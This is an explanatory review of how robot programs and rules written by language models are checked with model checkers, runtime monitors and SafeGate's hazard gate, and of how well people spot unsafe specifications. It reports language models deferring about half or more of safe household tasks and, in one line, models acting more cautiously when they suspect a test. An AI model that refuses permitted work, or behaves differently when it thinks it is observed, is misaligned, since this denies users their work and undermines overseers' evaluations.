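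People are the hardest thing to model. If we assume only that a person in the kitchen moves at up to one metre per second, then after four seconds, the length of a cart-pole test, they could be anywhere within four metres of where they started, which is most of the room. The verifier would report a possible collision for almost any robot, even one that is switched off. To prove anything useful, engineers have to assume more about the person or prove a weaker property of the robot, for instance that it is always standing still by the time anyone touches it. In the proof about the two cars, Kresse and colleagues assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if that car brakes.

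Trees written by a language model would also be harder to verify this way. VESPA can split a box because every question in its trees compares one measured number with a threshold. The Pittsburgh trees contain questions like "Is the robot approaching the user's side?", which an engineer would first have to define in terms of angles and distances. The proof would apply only to that definition.

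## Generated programs checked against written safety rules

The methods for decision trees work only when every condition compares a measured number with a threshold. Programs written by language models often check other kinds of conditions, such as whether a pedestrian is in view or whether a backpack is still in the room. Another family of methods treats each of these conditions as true or false, ignores distances and speeds, and searches for a sequence of events that breaks a written rule.

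### Two rules in temporal logic

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Here are two rules for a delivery robot, in words and in symbols:

- Never enter the road while a car is near: G(car near → ¬enter road)
- After picking something up, eventually put it down: G(pick up → F put down)

G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". The arrow means "if... then" and ¬ means "not". Two other common operators are X, which means "at the next step", and U, which means "until". For example, ¬collision U goal means the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way.

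One recording of the robot entering the road in front of a car is enough to prove that it broke the road rule. The parcel rule only requires the robot to put the parcel down eventually, so even a very long recording can't prove that the robot broke it. The robot might still put the parcel down a minute after the recording ends. To show that the program can break the parcel rule, a checker has to find a loop that the robot could repeat for ever while holding the parcel.

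Computer scientists call the road rule a safety property and the parcel rule a liveness property. These terms don't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. For example, "after trapping a hand, eventually let go" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, such as "let go within one second", turns it into a safety property.

### From a program to a counterexample

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, checked programs that GPT-4o-mini had written for a wheeled outdoor robot. The model could use three functions: one reports whether a pedestrian is in view, one sends a speed to the wheels, and one stops the robot. The rule was that the robot must not send a speed in the step after it sees a pedestrian:

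G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

The team asked for a right turn at an intersection and got two different programs. One of them broke the rule. Reduced to its essentials, the flaw looks like this:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

The program looks careful, since it checks for a pedestrian and stops. To find the problem automatically, the method goes through four stages:

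1. **Parse the program.** A standard parser produces a syntax tree, which records which commands sit inside which "if" or "while".
2. **Build an automaton.** Fixed rules turn each keyword into a small diagram of states and moves, and an algorithm joins the diagrams. Here the states are "check", "stop" and "drive".
3. **Add the environment.** The environment model has one state for every combination of true and false conditions, and any state can follow any other. One condition gives two states, and ten conditions give 1,024.
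4. **Search the combination.** A model checker called NuSMV explores every path through the program and the environment together, and reports a path that breaks the rule if there is one.

In this case the path has three steps. The robot sees a pedestrian, stops, and drives off. The program never checks again after the robot stops, so if another pedestrian has arrived in the meantime, the robot drives towards them. Replacing "if" with "while" would fix this, because the robot would keep checking until nobody was in view. The second program that Yang and colleagues received passed the check.

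The error in their other example is harder to spot. An indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge by asking people there to load it, and the rule was to ask only when both a person and the backpack were present. In one program, the robot asked one person for help and, if they said no, asked the next. The checker found that the first person could say no and walk off with the backpack. The robot would then ask someone else to load a backpack that was no longer there. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would be unlikely to catch this, which seems right.

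The environment model is very cautious. Pedestrians can appear, vanish and reappear at any step, so a proof doesn't depend on their behaving sensibly. But most liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually, will fail. If a pedestrian can stand in front of the robot for ever, no program that waits for pedestrians can be proved to finish the turn.

The use of fixed rules in the second stage also matters, because an error in translation produces a proof about a different program. The rules can't handle every construct in the programming language, but they translate without guesswork. Other researchers have language models do the translation. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, built a benchmark of 400 Python programs to measure how well models can do this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes a case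 study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained unresolved.

### Joining programs, and training on the verdicts

Long tasks produce large automata, so Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about joining programs. A sequence of programs satisfies a safety property if each program satisfies it and no join between two programs creates a violation. Their abstract states roughly this result but omits the second condition.

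That condition is easy to break. Suppose one program ends with a pedestrian in view, and the next begins by driving. Each satisfies the rule by itself, because the first has no step after the sighting and the second has no step before the drive. They break the rule when run back to back. An engineer still has to check where the programs join, but this is much less work than checking the whole sequence. The theorem covers only safety properties, so it doesn't apply to the parcel rule.

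The team also used the checker's results to improve the model. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs for random driving tasks, kept the ones that satisfied three rules, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of them. Nobody had to label the programs by hand. On new driving tasks, the probability that a program followed the rules rose by over 50%, to nearly 100%. Including one worked example in the prompt was equally effective and required no training.

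The improvement carried over to two other machines, an indoor robot and a robot dog, which had different functions and rules. The probability of compliance rose by 30% on average, though this figure is rough because the team generated only 20 programs per task. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes to begin with.

An empty program would satisfy all three driving rules, and the 30% figure measures only whether programs obeyed the rules. The team also ran several of the verified programs on real robots, and these completed their tasks.

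### VeBot: some checks before the run, others during it

In this kind of model, a pedestrian can only be present or absent, so the model can't show whether the robot has room to drive forward three metres. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that leaves such questions until the robot is running and has a map.

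In VeBot, the language model writes programs in a small robot language rather than Python. The language has commands such as `forward 3`, `goto 1,4,90` and `grasp "cup"`, plus conditions and loops. A compiler checks the program and sends any errors back to the model, with the line number and the cause. Once the program passes, a second checker compares each command with the robot's current map before the robot carries it out.

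| Stage | Example of what it rejects | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler: words | a number with two decimal points | structural |
| Compiler: grammar | `goto` with a position but no heading | structural |
| Compiler: "semantics" | `goto` before the mapping software has started | structural |
| During the run | `forward 3` with less than 2 m of free space | behavioural |
| During the run | `grasp "cup"` when the cup is out of reach | behavioural |

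Nie and colleagues call the third stage semantic, the normal term in compiler design, but it is a structural check because it covers only the text of the program. It tests whether variables exist, whether values have the right type and range, and whether certain commands come in the right order. The result would be the same whether the robot was in an empty room or a crowded one.

The checks during the run do depend on the surroundings. The checker predicts where each command in turn would leave the robot. If a command would cause a collision, it prompts the model for a new version. If the destination is in a part of the house the robot hasn't mapped, the robot drives to the nearest reachable point it knows, updates the map and checks again. It also pauses at any condition it can't yet evaluate, such as whether there is a bottle in the next room.

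This is a sensible way to handle an unknown house, but it assumes that nothing moves between the check and the robot's movement. The checker approves a whole series of commands before the robot starts, so the map may be out of date by the time the robot reaches the last one. Even a single `forward 3` takes six seconds at half a metre per second, long enough for somebody to step in the way. Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes during a movement to future work, so for now the behavioural guarantee is less reliable for people than for furniture.

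In simulation, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 household tasks with each of five language models, while no competing method got above 58%. On a physical robot, it completed 12 to 14 of 15 tasks, depending on the model, while the other methods completed 3 to 8. But a task counted as a success if the program ran without errors or failures, after up to five repairs. If a user said "I am thirsty" and the robot drove to the bedroom and stopped, that would meet the definition as written.

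### BehaVerify: a behaviour tree and its surroundings in one file

Behaviour trees need their own translation, because what a tree does depends on ticks and on which child was running. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) automated the translation for trees written with PyTrees, a common Python library. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the tool, in which the user writes the tree, the environment and the rules in one file, and the tool translates it for a model checker called nuXmv. For each rule, nuXmv either confirms that it holds or returns a counterexample, which BehaVerify can draw as one picture per tick.

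The kitchen robot's behaviour tree is small enough to check by hand in the same way. This is the version with the plain Fallback, which returns to whichever child was running:

```
Fallback (plain)
 ├─ Sequence
 │    ├─ Condition: is a person within 1 m?
 │    └─ Action: stop
 └─ Action: drive to the counter   (takes three ticks)
```

The rule is that the robot must not drive in any tick when a person is near: G(near → ¬drive). The state has two parts, which are whether a person is near (yes or no) and how many ticks of driving the robot has already done (0, 1 or 2). That makes six states. A person can come or go between ticks. Starting with nobody near, the search finds a violation at the second tick:

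| Tick | Person near? | Ticks driven so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | the condition fails, so the Fallback starts the drive |
| 2 | yes | 1 | the Fallback returns to the drive without checking the condition, and the robot keeps moving |

The reactive Fallback checks the condition at the start of every tick, so the robot drives only in ticks when nobody is near. The rule therefore holds in every state, and the checker would report a proof.

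Real trees have far more states, and one of BehaVerify's main contributions is checking them quickly. Modelling each visit to a node as a separate step makes the search very long, so BehaVerify calculates the result of a whole tick at once. In one benchmark, it checked a tree with 2,055 nodes in about two seconds, while the node-by-node version exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

The 2022 study applied the tool to the controller of an underwater robot with five warnings, including low battery and a nearby obstacle. One set of rules required each warning to trigger its own surfacing task in the same tick, and only the rule for low battery held. A looser set required only that some surfacing task start, and every rule held except the one for reaching home. So a counterexample doesn't always mean that the tree is wrong. If a robot with two warnings surfaces because of one of them,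 the first kind of rule was probably too strict.

A small change in wording can also reverse the result. In the tool's tutorial example, a drone on a grid picks its direction at random. It is true that the drone always remains able to reach its goal, but false that it will always eventually reach it, since it could fly north and south for ever. A user who confused the two claims could wrongly conclude that the drone is certain to arrive.

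In another test, the team had two neural networks steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. One chose correctly in 100% of its training examples and the other in 99.95%. BehaVerify proved that neither would ever hit an obstacle and that the first would reach every goal that wasn't inside one. For the second, it found a counterexample in which the drone stopped on the way and stayed there.

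### When the language model is the policy

All these methods check fixed output that a language model wrote earlier. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* instead checks, state by state, a language model that chooses every action itself. "Memoryless" means that the model sees only the current state, not the history. The researchers tested five small open models and passed a map of the states each one could reach to the model checker Storm.

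One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes, where moves often go sideways. Programs written by four of the five models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 96%, compared with 18% for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. For the fifth model, Mistral, the probability was zero.

In Storm's figures, Mistral's policy reached only four of the squares. The goal is six moves from the start, so the policy never reached it. The four states and ten transitions are exactly what would result if the model answered UP every time and slid back and forth along the top row. The rule only required staying out of the water. Under ¬water U goal, which also requires reaching the goal, the same policy would have scored zero.

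The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt would always get the same answer, and they verified the model together with the wording of the prompt and the software that reads its replies. A change to any of these requires a new check, which can be slow. Checking one model that reasons before it answers took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states, and ran out of time on a simulated stock market.

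Gross later had two much larger models write small fixed networks for the same lake. Each of the six networks reached the goal with a probability of 82%, the highest any policy can achieve on that ice. This isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, though, because the models differ so much.

### When a model writes the rule as well

Few robot owners can write temporal logic, so in *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) had language models write both the mission and the rule for an agricultural robot. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 turned the farmer's request into a mission, and a separate copy turned the same request into a rule without seeing the mission. The SPIN model checker then checked the mission against the rule.

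The rule might be wrong too, so other software generated examples of behaviour that the rule would allow. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5, judged whether these matched the request. This caught some misunderstandings. One request was for two CO₂ readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading of each tree or two of each. GPT-5 rejected the first version of the rule, and the model that had written it corrected its interpretation.

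The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, with five attempts at each of 14 missions. It did worst on two of the vaguer requests, succeeding in two of five attempts at each. The mathematical check is sound, but it compares one model's reading of a sentence with another's, and two copies of the same model may well misread it in the same way. Using a different company's model as the judge, as the Pittsburgh system does, reduces this risk but doesn't turn the judgement into a proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that verification by language models has no formal guarantee of soundness.

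The most instructive failure began with a farmer who asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row of seeds, based on a rough estimate of his field's length. The field measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave it. The models had been given the true dimensions. The results table lists what appears to be the same request with five successes out of five.

SPIN correctly found that the mission satisfied the rule, and the rule matched the request, but no rule required the robot to stay in the field. The system uses a restricted form of temporal logic that leaves out "always", so a model couldn't have written "always stay in the field" directly. It could have written "stay in the field until the mission is finished" if someone had asked for it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems need general constraints that apply to every mission.

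### Correct proofs about unsafe robots

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that a similar robot planner is correct only relative to the translated specification, the way its terms correspond to real things, and the modelled actions. A mistake in any of these can make the robot dangerous even though the proof still holds.

In the kitchen example, one added assumption is enough to make an unsafe tree pass the check. The version with the plain Fallback failed at the second tick. An engineer might then add a line to the environment model saying that nobody comes within a metre while the robot is driving. They might do this in good faith, perhaps because the robot is supposed to work only when the kitchen is empty. The new line excludes two of the six states, those in which a person is near and the robot is already moving. The safety rule holds in the other four, so the checker reports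 a proof. But the tree has not changed, and the robot would still break the rule if a child ran in while it was driving.

BehaVerify assumes that the environment changes only between ticks, so its proofs can miss what happens during a tick. Even the proof for the reactive Fallback depends on this assumption.

The words in a rule must also be linked to real objects and events. In the driving rule, "pedestrian" is true when the robot's detection function reports one. If the detector misses a child in dark clothing, the condition is false and the robot drives on without breaking the rule. A proof about the program can't reveal this error, because the model used in the proof includes the detector's output but not whether a child is actually there.

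Verification can also miss a flaw because no written rule covers it. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone controller that Ingrand had published, as closely as their tool, BehaVerify, allowed, and added a rule that the drone must land whenever its battery is critical. BehaVerify found a violation. If the battery first becomes low, the tree starts one response and records that it is running. When the battery then becomes critical, the tree returns to that response and skips the battery checks, so the drone doesn't land. The kitchen robot's smaller tree had the same flaw. The original analysis of the drone controller hadn't reported the flaw because its specification didn't cover the battery.

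Gross found the same kind of gap in the six taxi networks that were certain to complete two jobs, which was the only requirement. When he checked them against the rule about carrying a passenger on low fuel, four met it and the other two were certain to break it.

Finally, a rule can be present and wrong. One of the three driving rules that Yang and colleagues used for training reads:

G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

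The symbol ∨ means "or", so the part before the arrow is true when there is no pedestrian, no car, and a stop sign. As printed, the formula therefore forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign on an empty road. The team probably meant that the robot shouldn't stop without a reason, which the formula would express without the ¬ in front of "stop sign". This may be only a misprint, but if the checker used the formula in this form, it would have rejected programs that stop at the sign and kept as training examples programs that drive past it. The model's compliance score would then have risen as it learned to drive past stop signs on empty roads.

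## SafeGate: looking for hazards that no rule mentions

The farmer's robot would have driven out of its field because no rule required it to stay in, and a model checker can only report violations of the rules it is given. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. They write that rule-based verification "catches what the researcher or engineer thought to check for". Their system, SafeGate, developed at Purdue University, uses a language model to look for hazards in each command before the robot plans anything. Fixed rules then determine whether the robot may go ahead, must ask a question or must refuse.

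### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

SafeGate takes its vocabulary from the international standard ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. A bottle of bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard. A robot that puts the bottle next to a toddler creates a hazardous situation, and the child is harmed if they drink the bleach.

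SafeGate tries to break this chain in the middle. It counts a command as safe if carrying it out never leads to a foreseeable hazardous situation:

∀ s ∈ Trace, ∀ h ∈ HS: ¬h(s)

Trace is the sequence of states that the robot's plan passes through, and HS is the set of foreseeable hazardous situations for this command, room and user. The formula resembles the one for the kitchen robot, but an engineer defined that robot's safe states by hand, whereas in SafeGate a language model proposes the hazards. If the model proposes none, HS is empty and every plan satisfies the formula.

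### Twelve places to look

Take the command "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom". In the first of SafeGate's six stages, the model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of what the robot can do. It then works through a grid of 12 cells, which crosses three levels of information with four kinds of hazard. These entries are an invented illustration:

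| | Task: the command alone | Environment: adds the scene | User: adds the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | glass could break | a rug in the doorway could tip the robot over | the person may have a weak grip |
| Psychological | nothing obvious | the bedroom door is closed | the person may wake up in alarm |
| Operational | the robot may not recognise the bottle | the fridge holds two bottles | the robot may not know who is meant |
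| Consequential | the contents could be harmful | a bottle left on the floor could trip someone | the person may be a child |

The last row covers harm that happens after the robot has done its job, as when somebody trips over the bottle an hour later.

Obi and colleagues instruct the model to flag anything it doesn't know about the user instead of assuming the unknown is harmless. Here it should flag the bottle's contents and the person's age. The therapists in the Pittsburgh study found a similar step missing, a search for dangers the user hasn't mentioned.

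Asking about hazards separately, before any planning, also seems sensible. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on kitchen hazards and found that they could recognise the hazards accurately when asked, but were much less successful at dealing with them while planning a task.

In the second stage, SafeGate searches a library for a template that matches each hazard on the model's list. A template contains the conditions that prevent one type of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. A template for breakable objects, for example, might allow the robot to release the object only above a table. SafeGate fills in the blanks from the command and flags any hazard without a template.

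Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates themselves, drawing loosely on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. They cite section 5.4 for psychological hazards and section 5.5 for operational ones, but those sections of the standard (ISO, *Robots and robotic devices*, 2014) cover starting up the robot and static electricity. Section 5.12, on incorrect autonomous decisions, looks much closer to SafeGate's purpose. The team explains that it borrowed concepts from the standard and did not use the whole text, so drawing on the standard doesn't show that the templates meet it.

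### The gate's rules, in order

The third stage is the gate, which contains no language model. It goes down a list of rules and applies the first that fits:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | nothing can prevent a severe hazard | reject |
| R1b | it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard | defer: ask the user a question |
| R2 | a hazard has no template | defer: ask for a new template |
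| R3 | critical information is missing | defer: ask the user a question |
| R3b | the model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity | defer: ask the user a question |
| R4 | none of the above | authorise |

"Severe" means high or critical on a five-step scale. An order to throw a knife at somebody fails at R1. If every hazard listed for the bottle command has a template, that command reaches R3, where the gate pauses and prompts the user for what is in the bottle and who it is for. Suppose the user replies that it is water for her father. The model repeats its analysis with this information and finds only that the glass might break and that somebody might trip over the bottle. Both hazards have templates, so the gate authorises the command.

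The gate always gives the same decision for the same list of hazards and records which rule it applied, so an engineer can trace every refusal. But R1 and R1b apply only to severe hazards. If a hazard is moderate, has a template and can't be prevented, the gate still authorises the command. Obi and colleagues write that all the hazards identified are preventable when a command reaches R4, but the rules don't guarantee this.

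SafeGate's rules also use the severity of harm but not its probability, although engineers normally define risk as a combination of both, as ISO does. The rules would therefore reject a command with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious burn, but could authorise one that bruises somebody's foot every day.

A mistake in the second stage may be harder to notice. If SafeGate matches a hazard to the wrong template, the gate treats the hazard as covered and doesn't ask about it. The robot then follows conditions meant to prevent a different hazard.

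### From templates to a contract

Once the gate has authorised a command, the fourth stage combines the conditions from all the matching templates into a **task safety contract**. A contract has invariants, which must hold in every state, and guards, which must hold before a particular action. It also has abort conditions, which describe a danger and stop the robot if they become true. For the bottle, the contract might be:

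```
Invariant         the bottle is not on the floor
Guard             before letting go, the bottle is over the bedside table
Abort condition   someone is within 0.5 m while the robot is driving
```

SafeGate turns the contract into ordinary language and adds it to the instructions for a planner, which writes the robot's steps. In the fifth stage, SafeGate checks those steps against the contract using Z3, the program that found the losing game of Pong. The verifier goes through the plan one action at a time, updating a simple description of the world that includes where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot or sharp and which doors are open.

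Suppose the planner writes a four-step plan to go to the fridge, pick up the bottle, go to the bedroom and put the bottle on the floor by the bed. The verifier reports that the fourth step breaks both the invariant and the guard, and the planner tries again. If the plan still fails after a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. Like the temporal-logic checks, this proof covers only a simplified description of the world, which includes the robot's distance from each known person but not where those people will walk next.

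The sixth stage is a runtime monitor, which applies the same contract to the real robot. It checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation stops the robot at once, and the planner can't override the stop.

Like VeBot's checks, the monitor as Obi and colleagues describe it doesn't operate during an action. If a child runs in front of the robot while it is driving to the bedroom, the abort condition becomes true, but the monitor won't test it until the robot arrives. The robot therefore needs another way to avoid collisions while it drives.

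Stopping can also cause harm. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to write safety requirements, gives the example of a robot carrying hot soup near a child. The child darts forward, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills over the child. The system proposed limiting how hard the robot may brake when it carries something hot. SafeGate's monitor responds to every violation by halting the robot and refusing all further actions. A robot that halts with its arm pressing on somebody would stay there until a person intervened.

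### Testing the gate on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks, which experts had labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. A task is ambiguous if the right response is to ask for more information. The published percentages correspond to 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous tasks, which add up to 229, one short of 230.

SafeGate was compared with two language models that gave a verdict directly and with two rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard. SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) translates the user's command into temporal logic and blocks any step that would violate it. *SELP* defines safety as compliance with the command, so if somebody tells the robot to put a towel on a hot stove, the system is designed to make sure the robot does it. RoboGuard starts from safety rules people wrote in advance and uses a language model to work out how they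 apply to the robot's surroundings. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| System | Safe tasks authorised (of 83) | Unsafe tasks authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous tasks deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot defer |

SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. Its advantage over the rule-based systems on unsafe tasks is much too large to be due to chance. It also authorised six more safe tasks than SELP, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

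SafeGate authorised no unsafe tasks, but neither did GPT-4o on its own, so this result doesn't show that the grid and the gate made the robot safer. SafeGate's structure instead made the model defer fewer safe tasks. GPT-4o alone deferred 48.2% of them and Gemini 79.5%, treating requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf as if they needed clarification. People would soon stop using a robot like that, or stop reading its questions. Some of these deferrals may come from the wording of the prompts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model with a better prompt might do well without the extra stages.

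SafeGate may also have lost some useful caution. It deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, while GPT-4o alone deferred 91.3%. SafeGate must have authorised or rejected the other 33, but Obi and colleagues don't report how many of each. They suggest that it could settle some of these cases by structured reasoning, but by the benchmark's labels the robot should have asked. The team also reports an F1 score of 97.1%, which combines the share of unsafe tasks that a system blocks with the share of its blocks that are justified. This score excludes the ambiguous tasks.

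The team does list a version of the bottle command that starts at the fridge among those where SafeGate asked for clarification. SafeGate deferred 21 tasks in all. SELP would have authorised 16 of them and RoboGuard 15, which Obi and colleagues present as a failure to ask for clarification. But four of the 21 were safe, so a few of those authorisations may have been correct.

### How much zero out of 100 can show

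By the 3/n rule, a gate with no failures in 100 unsafe tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. If a household gives its robot 20 commands a day and one in 50 is unsafe, the robot receives 146 unsafe commands a year. At a 3% failure rate, the gate would let about four of them through.

Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the 100 tasks are a random sample of the unsafe commands real users would give. The benchmark is synthetic, and the team that produced it also wrote the seed templates, which seem to fit it well. Under R2, a single hazard without a template blocks authorisation, even if the hazard is negligible. So for each of the 77 safe tasks that SafeGate authorised, every hazard the model raised must already have had a template. In a home full of objects the team hadn't thought of, R2 would probably apply much more often, and SafeGate could become as hesitant as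 the plain models.

The mix of tasks was also unusual, since more than 40% were unsafe. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory and kitchen tasks with hazards hidden in the scene, reports that models tested on its early versions often treated the scenario as a possible test if they met a hazard straight away. The benchmark now places each hazard within a shift of ordinary work. If GPT-4o reacted similarly to SafeGate's benchmark, it may have acted more cautiously there than it would after a long run of routine tasks.

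The most basic limitation is that the gate can act only on hazards that the model has listed. If the model leaves one out, no rule covers it and the gate authorises the command. Hazards that arise from a combination of harmless-looking facts seem especially easy to miss. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, readings from several sensors. The models were almost perfect at noticing when one reading exceeded its limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high yet within their limits.

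A longer grid or a better model would reduce such omissions, but nobody could tell when the list was complete. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this is true of any hazard analysis done before deployment, even by human experts, because some kinds of failure are discovered only through accidents.

### Thirty simulated scenarios and some real robots

Obi and colleagues also tried 30 hazardous scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. There were ten of each of three types:

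- **Combined hazards**, where no single object or action is dangerous but the combination is.
- **Missing information**, where the robot should recognise that it doesn't know enough.
- **Later consequences**, where the action goes smoothly but leaves behind a danger for somebody else.

SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios. RoboGuard authorised 28, including every scenario of the second and third types. SELP rejected most of the scenarios with later consequences and about half of those with combined hazards, but it authorised all ten with missing information. The last result is to be expected, because SELP takes its constraints from the command, and "bring the bottle to the person" contains none.

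These scenarios show where fixed rules fail better than the benchmark does. They are weaker evidence for SafeGate, because all 30 were hazardous and a robot that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. The team reports a crash rate of 0% for SafeGate, defined as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator, but SafeGate executed none of the tasks, so the rate is undefined.

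It also means that no scenario reached the contract, the plan verifier or the runtime monitor. Only the tests on a physical robot covered those stages, and their results are qualitative. Obi and colleagues report that the templates effectively prevented unsafe commands, that the system asked for new templates when it needed them, and that the invariants were a useful safeguard while the robot was running. They don't give the number of trials, violations or unnecessary stops. There is therefore much less evidence for the half of SafeGate that deals with a moving robot than for the gate.

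### Who answers when the gate asks

The Pittsburgh system defers to a human only when a tree is badly formed. SafeGate does so when it finds a possible danger that it can't resolve, which is a much better reason. But in both systems, that human is the user.

When a fact is missing, the user is often the right person to ask. She knows what is in the bottle and who is in the bedroom, which a safety engineer doesn't. But SafeGate has to rely on her answer. If she mistakes cleaning fluid for water, the second analysis starts from a false premise. A user with dementia may not be able to answer reliably.

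If a template is missing, SafeGate prompts the user under R2 to create one. The user must then decide what conditions would make an unfamiliar hazard acceptable, and few users could do this well. SafeGate checks that the conditions use permitted terms, but an invalid term produces only a warning. This is another structural check, so it can't determine whether valid conditions are strict enough.

The order of the rules makes this worse. R1 rejects a severe, unpreventable hazard only if the hazard already has a template. If it has none, the command goes to R2, and SafeGate prompts the user who gave the dangerous command to write one. The next time, R1 can reject the command, but only if the model again classifies the harm as unpreventable. If the model classifies it as preventable under the conditions the user set, SafeGate may authorise the command.

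Sending these requests to a qualified safety engineer would clearly be better, but the engineer would start from the hazard the model had already described. Siddique argues that a model's analysis narrows what reviewers look for. He estimates, without having measured it, that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the model found, and he recommends that people do their own analysis before they see the model's. An engineer could do that for a new template, but not for a command whose hazards the model had missed completely, because the gate would authorise it without human review.

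## How reliably people and models find unsafe rules

Sending a doubtful rule to an expert makes a robot safer only if the expert can see what is wrong with the rule. Many researchers assume that people can find the faults when rules are short formulas or decision trees, because every symbol has a fixed meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that claimed people could easily interpret temporal logic. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

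### Capture the flag

Sixty-two adults took part, mostly from the general public. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple grid game in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players.

Each case consisted of a map and a set of rules for the blue team, written in a form of temporal logic that includes measured quantities and time limits. The rules didn't dictate every move. They excluded some plans and allowed the rest, and they counted as valid only if every plan they allowed would win. Here is an invented example:

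```
Reach the flag within 10 steps.
Be back home within 25 steps.
```

A route straight into a red player might obey both rules, so the rules are invalid. A careful route around the red players also obeys them, and someone who thinks only of that route would approve the rules.

Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a losing plan. They earned a small payment for each correct answer. The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text, or a decision tree.

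On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The form made no significant difference. The team didn't publish a separate figure for decision trees, but Siu told MIT News (2023) that accuracy was around 45% "regardless of the presentation type". Participants tended to prefer the English text and were most divided about the trees, which some found easiest and others hardest.

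Choosing among the three answers at random would score 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%. The average participant scored slightly lower than that.

### Approval bias

Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In a safety review, it is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting valid rules. They suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, even though a single losing plan makes the rules invalid.

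Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its correlation with score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in participants' rankings. The familiar group was very confident, and equally so whether its answers were right or wrong, so confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Siu and colleagues point out that these experts rarely check specifications by hand, and that experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful. The familiar group had only 13 people, so the size of any benefit is uncertain.

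The rules were no longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that rules in any real system would be much longer. Complexity had no significant effect in the experiment, but it ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

### Making reviewers show their work

Lincoln Laboratory ran a second experiment in 2024, with 55 participants and a similar game. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one route that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also rejected any route that broke the rules.

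| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The apparent improvement on the first experiment is hard to interpret, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, so a real gain of ten points could easily have gone undetected. But even the best group got a third of the cases wrong after spending twice as long on the task.

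The approval bias did not reappear, as participants were not significantly better at judging valid rules than invalid ones. The bias may therefore depend on how the task is set up. In two of the groups, approving a rule required three routes and rejecting it required only one, which may have made people more willing to reject.

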